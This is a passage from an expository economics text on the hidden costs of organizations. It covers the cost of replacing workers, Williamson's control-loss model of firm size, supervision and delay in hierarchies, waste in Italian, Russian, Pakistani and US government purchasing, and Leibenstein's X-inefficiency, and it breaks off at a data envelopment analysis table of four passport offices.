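Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, find much higher costs by studying unexpected deaths. They compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no death. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent the next year, and they became more likely to stay. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who had died. If the firms could easily have hired equally good replacements, the deaths should not have affected anyone else's pay.

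Over five years, these raises cost a firm an average of €534 per remaining worker, and each worker stayed an extra 0.022 years on average. By a rough calculation, the firm paid about €24,300 for each additional year of work it retained (534/0.022), or roughly one annual salary. An employer would have little reason to pay that much if hiring were cheap.

Jäger and colleagues also fitted a model in which firms weigh raises for existing staff against the cost of hiring. It implies that replacing one more worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that part of the rise in earnings came from longer hours. The cost was about twice as high where few other local workers had the right skills.

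The upper end of this range is hard to believe for ordinary turnover. About 17 percent of workers leave these firms in a normal year. At 65 to 278 percent of salary each, replacing them would cost 11 to 48 percent of payroll, and few small businesses could survive paying 48 percent. The model is also sensitive to its assumptions. With a more typical figure for how strongly customers respond to prices, the estimated replacement cost was 440 percent of salary, but this implied that new recruits earned minus €63,000 a year. The researchers chose a different figure partly because it gave plausible wages.

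The German data do not include output, so they do not directly measure how much a firm lost. Higher pay for the remaining workers is a transfer from the owner. But Adam Isen (2013) studied deaths at American firms and found that the firms lost more in revenue than they saved in labor costs. Kuhn and Yu's shops usually had time to find a replacement, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. When a worker dies unexpectedly, colleagues also lose any chance to ask where things are.

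When someone leaves, an employer may lose what that person and a colleague had learned about working together, even if the successor is equally skilled. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) studied American inventors whose co-inventors had died young. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4 percent less than similar inventors, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, and general disruption at the firm did not explain it.

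Much of the cost of replacing people would remain even if everyone in an organization wanted the same thing, since people would still retire, fall ill and die, and their successors would still have to learn the job. Zero turnover would not be ideal, because some departures make room for people better suited to the job, as at Safelite.

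## Layers of management and the limits to size

Turnover costs about the same share of payroll in a large firm as in a small one if people leave equally often and cost as much to replace. Other losses may grow faster than the firm does. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not do all production. A firm that could expand without becoming less efficient could buy its competitors, cut duplicated jobs and undersell any that remained. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, noted that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart has since passed two million employees, so any limit to size can change over time.

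### Who needs to talk to whom

The formula for pairs of rope pullers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, also gives the number of possible links in a firm of *n* people, since each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two people. Ten people have 45 possible links, 100 have 4,950, and 1,000 have 499,500. If every pair needed one minute a week to stay in touch, each person would spend nine minutes a week on it in a group of ten, almost 17 hours in a group of 1,000, and about 40 hours, a full working week, in a group of 2,400.

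A hierarchy avoids most of these links. If everyone except the top manager reports to one boss, a firm of 1,000 people needs only 999 reporting links. But a message between two workers in different divisions may have to go up through several managers and down again. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) point out in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that groups without bosses face a similar problem. A lawyer in a large partnership may not know which colleague can answer a question, so the partners choose someone to collect and pass on that information.

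### Williamson's model of control loss

Messages can change as people pass them on. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that orders and reports are distorted in the same way, and that this limits how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and control loss as the remainder.

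Suppose each manager has *s* subordinates and each step down the hierarchy preserves a fraction *a* of what the manager intended. A firm with *n* layers, counting the top manager as the first, has *s*^(*n* − 1) production workers. Only a fraction *a*^(*n* − 1) of the top manager's intention reaches them, so the firm's effective output is (*as*)^(*n* − 1).

The table shows a firm in which each manager has five direct subordinates and each step down the hierarchy preserves 90 percent of what the manager above intended. A worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would produce $100,000 a year after subtracting the cost of materials. Production workers earn $40,000 a year, and each manager earns one and a half times as much as the people directly below.

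| Layers | Production workers | Intention preserved | Output ($ millions) | Pay ($ millions) | Profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 81% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 125 | 73% | 9.1 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 41.0 | 35.6 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | 184.5 | 178.4 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 830.4 | 892.7 | −62.3 |

Each new layer multiplies total output by 4.5 but lowers output per worker. The larger firms pay about $57,000 per production worker, including managers' salaries, so they make a profit only if more than about 57 percent of the top manager's intention survives. Firms with six layers are just above that threshold, and firms with seven are below it.

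The best size is extremely sensitive to *a*. If each step preserved 95 percent instead of 90, the most profitable firm would have 11 layers and 9.8 million production workers. The model can therefore fit almost any firm size and is hard to test without a direct measurement of *a*. The army company commanders who received unexpected reports matched their superior's intent only about half the time, but most work is more predictable than the situations they faced.

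Firms can also choose how many subordinates each manager has. With ten each, a firm can reach 100 workers with three layers, whereas with five each it needs four. But a manager with fewer subordinates can give each more attention. If each step down preserves 90 percent of the top manager's intention with ten subordinates and 95 percent with five, 81 percent reaches the workers in the three-layer firm and 86 percent in the four-layer firm. The taller firm then has better control but must pay more managers.

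Control loss combines agency costs and coordination costs. Williamson wrote that it would exist even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and would be worse if they did not. Shared goals would therefore raise *a* but not bring it to 1.

One weakness of the model is that errors accumulate and are never corrected. In a real firm, a worker can ask about a strange order, and a top manager can check sales figures directly. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn nevertheless argue that every organization will eventually become uncontrollable, even if nobody in it ever cheats or shirks. They simulated a boss and an honest subordinate over 100 rounds of decisions, and control collapsed in eight of ten runs. But their first version produced no collapse until they assumed that distortion grows more than proportionally as the boss's information gets worse, so the simulation is weak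 evidence that real organizations must fail.

### Supervising the supervisors

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) asked how much control a firm would lose if shirking were the only problem. They found that shirking need not limit the firm's size. In their model, employees work harder when someone is more likely to check on them, and supervisors need checking too.

Suppose a supervisor can watch ten people closely enough that each brings in $20,000 more than his pay. The firm promotes a worker who had been producing $90,000 worth of goods and hires ten people for him to watch. It gains $200,000 and loses $90,000, for a net gain of $110,000. If the new supervisor's boss watches him as closely as before, he has as much reason to work as he had on the production line. The firm can then promote each of the ten new workers in the same way, and so on without limit.

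This result depends on employees not knowing when the supervisor is checking. If they know, they work only while being watched. Each hour of work then requires an hour of supervision, which requires another hour from the layer above, and so on up to the owner. The owner's hours therefore limit the size of the firm, unless the checks are random.

According to Mookherjee, later attempts to derive a limit on firm size from conflicting interests have had mixed success. Yingyi Qian (1994) derived one by assuming that each supervisor's effort multiplies the firm's revenue, so small shortfalls at every layer compound. But Mookherjee objects that Qian does not explain why supervisors' effort should matter beyond its influence on the people they supervise. Supervisors may also collude with the people they watch, which limits the firm's size in some models but not in others. *Organizational Diseconomies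 of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) derives a limit from the private information that managers can exploit at the owner's expense. Conflicting goals can waste money in a large firm, but economists do not agree on why they would waste a larger share of it than in a small one.

### Delay

Even people who agree completely need time to reach a decision. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organization's efficiency by the number of managers it needs and the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

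Suppose head office needs the total sales of 1,000 shops, and a manager takes one minute to process each figure. One manager would need 1,000 minutes. If ten managers each add up the figures for 100 shops at the same time, and an eleventh adds their ten totals, the job takes 110 minutes. More managers can reduce the delay further, but they can't eliminate it. Even if managers added all the figures in pairs at the same time, then did the same with the results, 1,000 shops would need ten rounds of addition, and a million shops would need 20. Most reports also take much longer to combine than sales figures.

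A large firm might try to avoid the delay by letting each division run like a small firm. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, explain why this may fail. If head office combines the divisions' forecasts, its decision relies on older information than a small firm would use. If it does not, the divisions are in effect separate firms.

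However, delay does not always make large firms less efficient. Information about one market can help predict sales in another, and unrelated risks partly cancel out. A large firm can also base a decision on fresh figures from some markets and older figures from the rest. In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt found that organizations can grow larger if lower levels make some of the decisions, but that delay and administrative costs still limit their size. The best size is smaller when conditions change quickly.

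Computers should raise this limit by speeding up the work, but a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked information technology to smaller firms. Van Zandt and Radner, who cite the study, suggest that the technology may also help competitors move faster, which would make any remaining delay more costly.

### Scarce knowledge

Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that hierarchies exist to save experts' time. In his model, nobody shirks or lies, and workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager who knows how to solve rarer ones. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the model.

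Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a fraction *F* of these problems, and each question a worker asks takes a fraction *h* of the manager's day. A team of *n* workers then uses *hn*(1 − *F*) of her day, so she can help at most 1/[*h*(1 − *F*)] workers. If workers can solve 80 percent of their problems and each question takes a quarter of a day, she can help 20 workers. If she can answer three-quarters of their questions, the team solves 95 percent of its problems, although only the manager, one person in 21, needs to learn how to solve the difficult ones.

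Scarce knowledge limits a firm's size only if the firm cannot duplicate the people at the top. Otherwise it could add identical teams forever at the same cost per unit. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg discuss a version of the model in which each firm has one chief executive. For a given number of management layers, the cost per unit eventually rises as the firm grows. But a larger firm can add a layer, and it typically has a lower cost per unit than a small firm. The theory therefore explains why firms have managers better than it explains why they stop growing.

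### What happens when firms add or remove layers

Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, tested Williamson's ideas on 784 American manufacturers, using 1998 as the base year. They used the number of management layers as a proxy for distorted communication. Larger firms had more layers, as expected, but the number of layers had no statistically significant effect on growth or profitability.

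Insulated top management seemed to matter more. A one-standard-deviation increase in insulation was associated with growth 0.61 standard deviations slower. Weak incentives were associated with lower profitability, and economies of scale with higher. These results suggest that agency costs hold large firms back more than garbled messages do, but the measurements are crude. Canbäck and colleagues inferred insulation from a company's age and its officers' years of service, and an old company may grow slowly because its market has stopped growing. The results also cannot be converted into a share of output.

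*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) found that manufacturers that expanded a lot added layers and paid lower average wages in the layers they already had, while those that expanded only a little kept the same layers and paid higher average wages. This fits Garicano's theory, in which employees need less knowledge, and so earn less, once a new layer of experts handles the hardest problems. *Exporting and Organizational Change*, by the same researchers, found this pattern among French firms that started exporting, with some evidence that exporting caused the change.

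Caliendo et al. (2020) estimated how adding a layer of management affected productivity in Portuguese firms. When a change in demand or productivity led a firm to add a layer, the quantity it produced from the same inputs rose by about 6 percent. Revenue from the same inputs fell by about 3 percent, because the firm sold its larger output at lower prices. In Williamson's model, a new layer always reduces output per worker, so the gain in quantity suggests that better use of knowledge outweighed any extra control loss. But these firms had good reason to add a layer, so the result does not show what would happen if every firm added one.

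Many large American companies removed layers of management near the top in the 1980s and 1990s. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006) studied more than 300 of them and found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter. Wulf (2012) concluded that chief executives of flatter companies had become more involved in decisions below them, so removing layers did not necessarily give subordinates more freedom.

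### Administrative overhead and the $3 trillion estimate

Counting managers is a poor way to detect control loss. In the firm in the table, managers make up 19 percent of the staff with three layers and 20 percent with six, although output per production worker falls by more than a quarter. In real organizations, the administrative share of staff may even shrink with size. The sociologist Peter Blau (1970) found that larger American state employment agencies had proportionally fewer administrative staff, though the share fell more slowly as size increased.

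The best-known estimate of the cost of excess overhead comes from the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini (2016), who put it at more than $3 trillion a year in the United States, or about 17 percent of GDP. They counted 23.8 million managers, supervisors and administrators in 2014, one for every 4.7 other employees. A few companies they admired, such as the steelmaker Nucor and the tomato processor Morning Star, had far fewer managers per employee. Hamel and Zanini assumed that the whole economy could run with about one for every ten, which would free 12.5 million people for other work.

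They then used an Australian survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which employees reported spending about 16 percent of their time complying with internal rules. They assumed that half of that time achieved nothing, which added the equivalent of another 8.9 million American workers, for a total of 21.4 million. If the rest of the workforce could produce all of existing GDP alone, each remaining worker would produce about $141,000. Multiplying $141,000 by 21.4 million gives the $3 trillion.

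Most of this total depends on the assumptions that the economy needs only half its managers and that half of all internal compliance is useless. Hamel and Zanini chose their model companies for their success, and those companies' methods may not work elsewhere. As with the plywood cooperatives, people who dislike working without a boss can avoid such companies. Many of the surplus managers presumably also do some planning or training that somebody else would have to take over.

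The last step also overstates the gain, because workers' output depends partly on machines and buildings. Moving 21.4 million people into production would increase the productive workforce by about 17 percent. If a 1 percent increase in labor alone raises output by 0.6 percent, output would rise by only about 10 percent until investment caught up, giving a multiplier of 1.10 instead of 1.17. Even this figure combines agency and coordination costs, since somebody would still have to schedule shifts if everyone agreed on the goals.

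### Why large firms can look efficient

Large firms tend to be more productive than small ones and to pay more, though one might expect the reverse if losses grow with size. Charles Brown and James Medoff (1989) found that large American employers paid more than small ones, even after adjusting for differences between workers. Todd Idson and Walter Oi (1999) argued that workers in large firms are also more productive. Part of the pay gap may be an enforcement rent, if large employers find it harder to watch workers and so have to make their jobs more worth keeping.

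These findings are compatible with larger internal losses in large firms, because productive firms tend to grow. In a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, the most talented managers run the largest firms. Suppose a firm with an excellent manager could produce $200,000 per worker without internal losses, and an ordinary firm could produce $100,000. If the first firm has 10,000 employees and loses 30 percent of its potential output, while the second has 100 employees and loses 10 percent, the large firm still produces $140,000 per worker and the small one $90,000.

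Firms also tend to stop growing before their losses become severe. In the example of Williamson's model, no sensible owner would add a seventh layer, so researchers would never observe the $62 million loss. Firms with better control can grow larger before they stop. The firm that preserves 90 percent of intention per step stops at six layers, with 59 percent left, while the firm that preserves 95 percent stops at 11 layers, with 60 percent left. A researcher who compared them would find almost the same total loss of intention at 3,125 production workers as at 9.8 million, and might conclude that size makes no difference. Yet if the first firm grew to 11 layers, it would preserve only 35 percent.

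This selection effect makes existing firms a poor guide to the losses they would suffer if they were much larger. Better evidence comes from organizations whose size changes for reasons other than profit. In 2007, Denmark merged 239 municipalities into 66. Jens Blom-Hansen and colleagues found that larger municipalities spent less per inhabitant on administration (2014), but that the mergers had no consistent effect on total spending (2016). Costs fell for some services and rose for others.

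Danish municipalities are too small to show what happens in an organization with a million employees. An army or a national health service can be that large, and no competitor will replace it if it becomes inefficient. It may therefore keep operating at a size where a private firm with the same losses could not survive.

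## Waste in government purchasing

A ministry with no competitors can overpay for paper and laptops for years. The sums are large, since most governments spend about 15 percent of GDP on goods and services from private suppliers. Waste in these purchases is also unusually easy to measure, because two hospitals that buy the same printer ought to pay about the same price.

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, call waste active if the official who makes the decision benefits from it, and passive if he does not. An official who takes a bribe to pay €1,300 for a €1,000 laptop causes active waste. If he pays €1,300 because no cheaper supplier was willing to do the paperwork, the waste is passive.

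A needlessly strict specification can be passive or active waste. Suppose a school orders desks one centimeter below the standard height, and only one factory makes them. The waste is passive if the official copied the height from an old contract, and active if he chose it because his brother-in-law owns the factory. An auditor can't tell which from the contract alone, because it lists the same height in both cases.

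Purchases rushed at the end of the year are also hard to classify. Many governments take back whatever a department has not spent by then. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week earlier in the year, and that computing projects bought at year end received lower quality ratings. A clerk who rushes an order through gains nothing from it, but the waste is active if a department head orders the rush to protect next year's budget, because the department head benefits.

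### The Italian purchasing agency

In 2000 Italy set up a central purchasing agency called Consip. It negotiates agreements that require a supplier to deliver a product at a fixed price to any public body that orders it. Bandiera and colleagues used a survey to study how public bodies responded. The survey covers 6,068 purchases of 21 standardized goods, such as paper, office chairs and laptops, by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail.

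Some public bodies consistently paid more than others for goods with the same recorded features. An earlier version of the study, *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2008), reports that central government paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous bodies such as universities, with local government in between. According to a summary in FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Competence and Procurement Renegotiations*, the bodies would have saved 21 percent of their spending if all of them had paid as little as the one at the 10th percentile of prices. For Italy as a whole, the saving could be 1.6 to 2.1 percent of GDP.

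At those prices, the same budget would buy 27 percent more goods (1/0.79 = 1.27), but the economy would not produce that much more. When a ministry overpays for an ordinary laptop, the extra money is a transfer to the seller. The economy loses output if the ministry's odd requirements or slow paperwork raise the seller's costs.

Price gaps alone cannot show whether officials were corrupt or merely inefficient. Bandiera and colleagues separated the two by looking at who switched to Consip, an approach that economists call revealed preference because it infers people's motives from their choices. In a simplified version, an official can buy a laptop from his usual supplier at price *p* or from Consip at price *q*. He values each euro he saves his employer at λ, which is less than a full euro because the money isn't his. If he gets a private benefit *b* from the usual supplier, and switching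 costs him trouble worth *t*, he will switch when

λ(*p* − *q*) > *b* + *t*

Suppose Consip charges €1,000, λ is 0.25 and avoiding the trouble of switching is worth €20 to an official. An honest official who pays €1,050 would save his employer €50 by switching, but he values that saving at only €12.50, so he stays with his supplier. An honest official who pays €1,300 values the saving at €75 and switches. But if the supplier who charges €1,300 also gives him a €100 bribe, he stays. The bodies that pay the highest prices should therefore be the keenest to use Consip if waste is mostly passive, and should avoid it if waste is mostly active.

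The bodies that paid the most were more likely to buy from Consip. After Consip offered a product, ministries still made 47 percent of their purchases elsewhere, compared with 80 percent for universities. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that 83 percent of the waste was passive. If the same split applies to the 21 percent saving, active waste accounted for less than 4 percent of these bodies' spending.

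### Bribes and laziness that the test can miss

Ministries may have switched because the law required it. Central government had to use Consip from 2000 to 2002, and the requirement was briefly extended to all public bodies in 2003. Officials still had some choice, since they could avoid the requirement by declaring that Consip's products did not meet their needs, but making that declaration was inconvenient.

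The test can also misclassify small bribes. If the official in the example received €40 instead of €100, he would still switch, because €75 is more than €60. His earlier overspending would look passive even though he had profited from it.

Laziness is a bigger problem for estimating how much of the waste is an agency cost. An official who accepts the first price he hears because comparing prices is tedious serves his own interest at his employer's expense. Ordering from Consip is even less work, so he will switch, and the test will count his waste as passive. The 83 percent therefore does not measure the share of waste that would remain if all officials wanted what the government wants.

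Bandiera and colleagues also studied only standardized goods, for which an inflated price is easy to notice. A corrupt official can hide a bribe more easily in a building contract. And if every public body overpaid by the same amount, comparing them would reveal no waste.

Unrecorded differences in quality could make the waste look larger than it was. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that buying through Consip lowered prices by 28 percent compared with buying elsewhere. Lotti and colleagues found that Consip's arrival also lowered prices elsewhere by 22 percent. Accounting for this raised the estimated saving to 37 percent, but when they also accounted for brands, it fell to 20 percent. Differences in brands may likewise explain some of the price gap between ministries and universities.

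Evidence from Italian hospitals suggests a larger role for corruption. Baldi and Vannoni compared the prices that 52 local health authorities paid for selected drugs between 2009 and 2012. Central purchasing saved the most, up to 50 percent, in areas with more corruption or weaker institutions. Corrupt areas may also have less competent officials, so this result does not show that bribes caused the high prices.

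Some officials have also tried to avoid central purchasing. *Procurement Centralization in the EU* examines Italian contracts from 2015 to 2017, when many public bodies stood to lose the power to buy for themselves under new rules. Bodies moved purchases ahead of the deadline and split contracts into lots small enough to be exempt. Officials probably would not have gone to this trouble if the waste did nothing for them. They may have had corrupt reasons, but they may also have wanted a responsive local supplier.

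### Russian officials who change employers

In Russia, schools, hospitals and ministries work with procurement officers to make purchases, and many officers work with several organizations over time. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses these changing pairings to separate the officer's influence on prices from the organization's. If a hospital pays less for the same gloves after a new officer arrives, and the officer's other clients also pay less, the officer is probably the reason.

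A study of 16 million government purchases from 2011 to 2016 used software to read the contracts and group purchases of nearly identical goods. Purchasing officers and their organizations accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices, in roughly equal shares. That figure measures differences in price, not the share of money wasted. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year.

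Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so their lower prices did not mean lower quality. Effective buyers set lower maximum prices and admitted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict who was effective, which agrees with the Italian result.

However, Best and colleagues studied electronic auctions in which the officials do not know who is bidding. These auctions made up only about half of government purchasing, and an official who wanted to favor a friend might have chosen another method. The officials also received flat salaries, so some of those who paid high prices may have been capable but not trying very hard.

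### More freedom or more pay in Pakistan

Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat (2021) ran an experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab to test whether officials buy badly because they lack motivation or because rules get in their way. It covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who normally needed government auditors to approve their purchases. The researchers gave a random group more cash to spend without prior approval and limited the documents that auditors could demand from them. Another group could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both changes, and a fourth got neither.

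Giving purchasing officers more freedom, without bonuses, lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. Prices fell more where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year, perhaps because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they lowered prices where the auditor was prompt, because a reason to bargain harder is of little use to an officer who cannot get a purchase approved.

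The experiment is strong evidence that checks on officials can cost more than they save, at least for ordinary supplies. It doesn't show that conflicts of interest were unimportant. An auditor may delay a file to avoid blame or effort, and that delay is also an agency cost, one level up.

### Italian towns that left money unspent

Governments can also waste an opportunity by leaving available money unspent. *Declining Free Lunch* (Fritz, Incoronato and van der List, 2025) studied European Union development funds in about 8,000 Italian municipalities over two funding periods, from 2007 to 2020. The money came from outside the regions' own budgets, and they could not keep what they didn't use. Even so, 20 percent of the money committed to approved projects was never paid out. Projects that never started accounted for 5.2 percentage points of this, unfinished projects for 13.5, and savings on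 completed projects for the rest.

Municipalities with more staff per inhabitant left less money unspent, while the number of local corruption cases made no difference to the total. Fritz and colleagues take this as a sign of passive waste. But the link with staffing is weak. An increase of one standard deviation in staffing went with a fall of only about one percentage point in unspent money, and better-run towns may hire more people. Municipalities with more corruption cases had more money committed to unfinished projects, possibly because a dishonest official can profit from the early contracts and then lose interest.

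The 20 percent does not measure lost output, because money that a town never receives can pay for something elsewhere. It also omits money spent on projects that are never finished, which may be the worst waste. If a town spends €3 million on a €5 million bridge and then stops, the measure includes the €2 million it did not spend but not the €3 million it did.

### The savings claimed in Washington in 2025

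The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk initially led, treated cancelled contracts as a measure of waste. Musk originally spoke of saving $2 trillion. By October 2025, DOGE claimed to have saved $214 billion through cancelled contracts and grants, staff cuts and other steps.

Much of the savings DOGE claimed on contracts was money that agencies had never committed. Suppose a contract allows an agency to order up to $100 million of work, and the agency has committed $30 million and spent $25 million. If the agency cancelled the contract, DOGE would count the uncommitted $70 million as a saving, but the agency would recover at most the $5 million it had committed and not spent. In August 2025 Politico examined contracts for which DOGE claimed $32.7 billion in savings, and found that agencies had recovered about $1.4 billion,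 or 4 percent.

Politico's figure may understate the savings, because an agency that cancels a contract also avoids orders it would have placed later. But the New York Times reported in December 2025 that DOGE's 13 largest savings claims were all incorrect. Two of them, totaling $7.9 billion, were for canceling Defense Department contracts that were still in force. Total federal spending rose by about 4 percent in fiscal year 2025.

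Even an accurate list of cancelled contracts would not measure waste, because the government also loses whatever it was buying. The Italian and Russian studies avoid this problem by comparing prices for the same goods.

### Rules against dishonesty and help for the incompetent

If most waste benefits no official, a rule aimed at dishonest officials can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year, and dishonest officials control $10 million of it and waste a fifth of that. A rule that stops them completely saves $2 million. But if the paperwork makes every purchase 3 percent more expensive, the rule costs about $3 million. The same rule would be worth having if dishonest officials controlled a third of the budget.

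One weakness of this calculation is that researchers measure active waste in countries that already have rules against it, so a low figure may mean that the rules work. Ferenc Szucs (2024) studied a Hungarian reform that gave officials more discretion over smaller contracts, and found that prices rose and the winning firms were less productive. Decio Coviello and colleagues (2018), by contrast, found that more discretion in Italian public works did no harm and may have improved results.

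The effect of a rule can also depend on who applies it. Russia at times paid winning bidders only 85 percent of their bid if their goods came from abroad. Where buyers were ineffective, few firms bid even without this rule, and the handicap on foreign goods encouraged local firms to compete. Best and colleagues estimate that the rule lowered prices by 12 percent among the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7 percent among the most effective, and that some of the most effective buyers paid more under it.

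An official who doesn't know what a projector should cost will overpay even if he has no conflict of interest with taxpayers, and better information can prevent this. The 22 percent fall in prices outside Consip came mainly from less competent buyers and complicated products such as laptops and fax machines. The fall did not depend on whether Consip had a current offer, so the threat of switching to Consip probably didn't cause it. Lotti and colleagues conclude that officials learned what they ought to pay from Consip's published prices, although a public price also makes a bribe harder to hide.

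Competence can also depend on how well colleagues work together. FREE Policy Briefs describes research by Francesco Decarolis and colleagues on US federal contracts for services and construction, which used staff surveys to measure each office's competence. The most competent agencies, such as NASA, get the hardest projects and so have more delays, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in competence that followed the deaths of managers and other key employees. An increase of one standard deviation in competence reduced delays by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent. Cooperation within the office seemed to matter more than individual skill or incentives, which suggests that part of what looks like incompetence is a coordination cost.

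## How far organizations fall short of best practice

An auditor can spot an overpriced laptop by checking what other offices paid for the same model. Most organizations produce something less standard, so economists compare all the resources an organization uses with all it produces, and estimate how much more the best performers get from the same resources. In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein named this shortfall X-inefficiency, which means producing less than the available inputs and technology allow, for reasons inside the organization. He avoided "motivation inefficiency" because he thought motivation was a major cause but not the only one.

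### Leibenstein's comparison with monopoly

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, compared this shortfall with allocative inefficiency, the loss when an economy makes too much of some goods and too little of others. Monopoly is the textbook cause. A monopolist raises its price, and some customers stop buying although they would have paid more than the product cost to make. The loss to the economy is roughly

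½ × price increase × fall in quantity × monopolies' share of national output

with the first two changes written as fractions. Suppose monopolies produce half of national output and charge 20 percent too much, and customers respond by buying 30 percent less. The loss is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × ½, or 1.5 percent of national output. Leibenstein called these figures enormous, since estimates at the time put monopoly prices only about 8 percent above competitive ones. With that markup and the same sensitivity to price, the loss falls to 0.24 percent.

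Arnold Harberger had reached an even smaller figure in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted in 2009), estimating that ending monopoly in the United States would raise income by no more than one-thirteenth of 1 percent. His data covered only a sample of manufacturing companies in the 1920s, but Leibenstein collected several other estimates of the losses from monopoly and tariffs, and most were also well below 1 percent.

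Even mild X-inefficiency could cost more than this. If monopolies made up a third of the economy and lax management raised their costs by 0.3 percent, the waste would equal a tenth of 1 percent of national income. Leibenstein thought the true figure was far higher. He cited two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart, one of which had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other for many years. The weaker refinery improved quickly under new managers with the same workforce. In a British study of 600 consulting jobs, productivity rose by 53 percent on average.

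Much of Leibenstein's other evidence came from advisers whom the International Labour Organization sent to factories in Asia and the Middle East. The advisers rearranged machines, reduced waste or changed how workers were paid, without buying new equipment, and he reported cost reductions often above 25 percent. Those reductions apply to labor and sometimes capital, not to total cost. In one Pakistani weaving operation, output per worker rose by 50 percent, so each yard of cloth needed a third less labor. If wages were 30 percent of the mill's costs, the total cost per yard would have fallen by only 10 percent.

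Leibenstein conceded that his cases might not be typical, and he was comparing individual factories with whole economies. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note on his article, he put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times allocative inefficiency "at times", which is a claim about particular cases. Better evidence has since come from industries that lost protection from competition. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* describes industries where productivity at individual factories often doubled within a few years of a monopoly's end. The wasted inputs had been worth as much as 20 to 30 percent of the industry's value added. These are also selected cases, but they support Leibenstein's view that organizations under little pressure waste far more than Harberger's formula can measure.

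### Stigler's objection

In 1976 George Stigler, a leading defender of standard price theory, argued that X-inefficiency was not waste, because a person who works less hard is producing more of something else, such as leisure. Suppose a carpenter could make ten chairs a day but makes eight, and each chair is worth $20 more than its materials. His employer loses $40 of output. If the carpenter would need $30 to make up for the extra strain of making the other two chairs, the net loss is only $10. If he would need $50, he is right to stop at eight.

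George Stigler attributed other gaps to unmeasured inputs. A workshop with a better foreman has an extra resource, even if the accounts list one foreman in every workshop. *What is X efficiency?* (2016), an article on the education website Peped, reports that he also argued that information and contracts are costly. That argument resembles Jensen and Meckling's defense of agency costs, which was also published in 1976.

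The dispute settled little. Leibenstein replied in *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), accusing Stigler of nonscientific appeals. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, noted that Stigler had offered no evidence to disprove X-inefficiency, and Roger Frantz, who criticized other parts of Perelman's article, agreed on this point. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concluded that Leibenstein and Stigler were mostly talking at cross purposes.

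Stigler's points affect an output multiplier differently. The carpenter values his leisure, but it leaves the workshop two chairs short, and he would make at least some of them if he cared about the workshop as much as its owner does. His leisure therefore counts toward lost output, although its value to him has to be subtracted from an estimate of lost welfare. An unmeasured input is a more serious problem, because if the better workshop owes its lead to a gifted foreman, agreement about goals would not bring the other workshop up to the same level.

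### A frontier with four offices

To measure inefficiency, researchers first estimate an efficient frontier, the most output that any producer gets from given inputs. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) builds this frontier from the best producers in the data. Leibenstein and Shlomo Maital used DEA in *Empirical Estimation and Partitioning of X-Inefficiency* (1992).

Suppose four passport offices each process 1,000 applications a week.

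| Office | Staff | Scanners | DEA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 1.00 |
| B | 22 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C | 40 | 3 | 1.00 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 0.80 |

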